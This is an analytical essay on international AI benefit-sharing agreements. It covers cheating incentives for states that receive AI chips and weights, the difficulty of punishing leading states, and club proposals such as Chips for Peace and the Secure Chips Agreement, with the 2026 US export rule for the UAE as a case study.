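A recipient can cheat in more ways than a giver. It can take the technology but not pay for the safety measures it promised. It can pass weights or chips to a third country, or use them to develop a frontier programme it had agreed to give up. Dennis and colleagues describe the first as a collective action problem, in which every state gains if all follow common safety standards but each may gain more by ignoring them. Some states may not join because they fear the rules would hold back their own AI industries.

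A recipient's temptation to cheat depends on what it receives and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country receives chips and services worth $100 million a year under the treaty. If it also had a model's weights, it could secretly sell them for $300 million, but would lose five years of deliveries, worth $500 million, if the provider found out. The sale would be profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was at least 60%. If the country had only hosted access, it might make $50 million by reselling accounts, and a chance of discovery above 10% would be enough to deter it. Hosted access makes cheating less attractive because it leaves the recipient with less to sell and gives the provider a record of what its customers do.

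O'Keefe worries most about a state that leaves the agreement and keeps the weights and chips it has received. He wants sharing to be useful to recipients but safe if they defect, and admits that nobody has designed such a scheme. In the race model, the penalty for defecting is an end to deliveries. A state would still keep what it had already received, so the penalty works only if future deliveries remain worth having.

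Belfield thinks states would join and comply, at least where chips are concerned, because a state can't usefully stockpile them. New generations make old chips uncompetitive within a few years. That argument holds for a state racing to be first, but a state could fall behind and still build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, three years after its expulsion, a state that kept up with the methods could use its old chips to train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. The model would still be behind the leading ones, but possibly well past the treaty's threshold for danger.

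### Who could punish a leading state

A leading state could lose a case in court and carry on as before. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels and mining harbours in Nicaragua, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid. In 2016 a tribunal under the Law of the Sea Convention rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China called the ruling null and void. Both countries could also veto a Council resolution on an AI dispute.

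Economic retaliation works better for large economies than for small ones. Antigua won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. More than a decade later, the two governments had still not settled. The country with the rural nurses would have about as little leverage as Antigua. The right to ignore an AI company's copyright would also do little for its ministry if the ministry had never received the model's weights.

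The states that could seriously hurt a leading state are its suppliers. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC alone makes 90% of advanced AI chips. If Taiwan stopped deliveries of these chips, or the Netherlands stopped deliveries of ASML's machines, the American AI industry would soon be in serious trouble. But Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so neither is likely to do this to punish Washington for failing to send a poor country the chips it was owed.

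Without an effective penalty, recipients have to rely on the leading state's promise, which becomes less reliable the longer they must wait for delivery. The government that signs may lose an election before the first delivery. American chip policy has already changed this quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave different tiers of countries different access to advanced chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Fourteen months later, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to write a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A treaty is harder to drop than a regulation, though American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

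A promise to share "once the technology is mature" is even harder to believe, for the same reason that the leader in the race model can't credibly promise a share of the decisive discovery. Other states may therefore reject a deal that would benefit them if they could trust it.

The usual remedy is for both sides to act on their promises sooner. They could take small steps that either can reverse. China, for example, might halt certain training runs but keep its data centres ready to restart them if American deliveries stopped. The leading state could also deposit $10 billion with a neutral bank and forfeit the money if it failed to deliver. The deposit might protect a poor country's supply of hosted access, but it would not secure the delivery of a model that the leading state thought was worth $100 billion to keep.

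### Sharing as a reward for membership

If punishing a leading state is so hard, it may be better to design an agreement that the leading states have their own reasons to keep. Several proposals do this by forming a club in which only states that accept safety rules get access to AI. These include Chips for Peace, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears superintelligent AI would kill everyone. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), combines a similar ban with a general promise to spread benefits.

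| Proposal | What it offers members | What members must do | If a member breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Help from the states that gain most from AI | Regulate frontier AI and keep dangerous systems from non-members | It risks expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software |
| Belfield | Permission to import the most advanced chips | Meet an international agency's safety standards and track their chips | It can't import those chips until it complies again |
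| Scher and colleagues | Supervised use of AI chips | Ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and some AI research | Other members can use diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures |
| Miotti | Cooperation on spreading benefits | Ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations | The parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose |

Only O'Keefe's proposal contains anything like an obligation to share. States that stand to benefit most from frontier AI "would be obligated to contribute" to programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants recipients to help write the terms from the start, because some developing countries feel that the IAEA's programmes never delivered what was promised.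 But he gives no amounts and expects funding to be a problem.

The Secure Chips Agreement applies Article III of the NPT to chips. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a state unless it met the safety standards. A state that complied would be allowed to buy the chips, but the seller could still refuse or charge too much. The country with the rural nurses could pass every inspection and be no better off, because it can't afford a frontier data centre. A rich country that wants one would gain a lot from complying.

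The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give states a reason to join by putting non-members at a large disadvantage. Under Article I, only parties may own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and "Non-Parties are denied such access". They also suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage states to join. The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, but Scher and colleagues accept that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to it.

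A halt to training better models would make concealment less rewarding in one respect. The leading states could not legally develop better models to withhold, and keeping their existing models secret would lose some of its value. But a state that broke the ban would have even more reason to hide the resulting model.

Miotti's Article VII is the weakest of the four promises. Each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A state would comply by attending meetings and making sensible suggestions, even if no programme resulted. Article II also forbids the transfer of any system above the compute limit. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times that limit, so the treaty would ban both using GPT-4 and sharing its weights.

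### Sharing benefits and sharing power

What a club must offer a state depends on what that state gives up by joining. A leading state shares benefits when it provides something useful that hardly changes the balance of power, such as a new medicine or cheap hosted access for the nurses. It shares power when it lets the recipient act against the leading state's wishes or gives the recipient a say in its decisions, for example through unmonitored use of its best model or a vote on whether to deploy the next one. The line between the two is blurred, because a large enough irrevocable grant of money also makes the recipient more powerful.

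The benefits of sharing may be enough to persuade most countries to join. They have no frontier AI programme to abandon, so a reliable AI assistant for the health ministry could well be worth a safety law and an annual inspection. But China would have to give up the chance to lead in a technology that both it and the United States think will decide their relative power. If it received only services that the United States could cut off, it would depend on its main rival and gain little in return. It would probably insist on a share of power as well, which is what the United States least wants to give it.

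Dennis and colleagues think that a United States with an overwhelming lead might still offer its competitors something to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to raise harder political and security problems than sharing with other countries would. Scher and colleagues' draft would share power more directly, through an Executive Council in which China would help decide what American companies could train. They acknowledge that their plan gives up America's technological lead. In exchange, the United States would have the same influence over Chinese companies.

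### What the Emirates gave for American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) recently obtained better access to AI chips in return for commitments, without any treaty requiring it. On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department removed it from two groups of countries that face extra export restrictions over chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies, two local AI companies and certain American companies receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. A Reuters report by Freifeld names the local companies as G42 and Core42, and lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American ones. Other businesses in the country still need a licence or the department's approval, and the exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations.

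The UAE secured looser US export controls partly by making promises. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed that it would make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The rule also cites military reasons, including years of cooperation against Iran.

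There is some evidence that such conditions change behaviour. Morgan Lewis reports that certain UAE companies had already built compliance systems to meet the American demands on cybersecurity, physical security and diversion that came with earlier permissions. The rule is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether the new commitments will hold.

The terms also show what a leading state can ask for when it has no obligation to share. The two UAE companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status, and the rule doesn't define the phrase. This condition might defeat the purpose for a government that wanted chips to build an AI industry of its own. American export law let the department issue the rule without public consultation and put it into effect the day it was announced. A later government could presumably withdraw it just as fast.

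In 2024 Belfield thought that the UAE might resent an agreement that limited its access to chips. The UAE instead got a special arrangement that few other countries could copy. The country with the rural nurses could promise to prevent smuggling, but it lacks the money to invest in American data centres and the forces to help against Iran.

American policy advisers mostly favour more bargains of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, recommended revising the system of country tiers and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a security think tank, wanted to continue the data-centre partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere. If these bargains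 keep working, Washington will have even less reason to accept a general duty to share.

### The states outside the club

A club rewards its members partly by keeping others out, so critics can object that it would leave most of the world worse off. Poor states may lack the money for inspectors and secure data centres. Others may reject rules that the leading states wrote for their own convenience. Belfield concedes that his agreement could attract the same complaint as the NPT, that it unfairly allows some states to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to the rest.

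His defenders can reply that the NPT has 191 parties despite that complaint. Membership may also require little of a country that trains no frontier models. It might have to pass a short law, register one data centre and admit an inspector once a year, and a common fund could pay for all three. O'Keefe would open his club to most states that accept its terms, though he leaves undecided whether only democracies should qualify. This seems a good answer to the worry about exclusion, but it doesn't guarantee that poor members would get anything. A right to buy chips would not help them much. They would need something like his obligation on the states that gain most, with the amounts specified.

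Two rival clubs might also form, one around the United States and the other around China's WAICO. O'Keefe expects his club would have to compete with Chinese offers of technology that come with fewer conditions. The health ministry could then bargain for a better price. But if one club offered it a good enough model without inspections, the other would have to relax its safety rules or offer much more to attract it.
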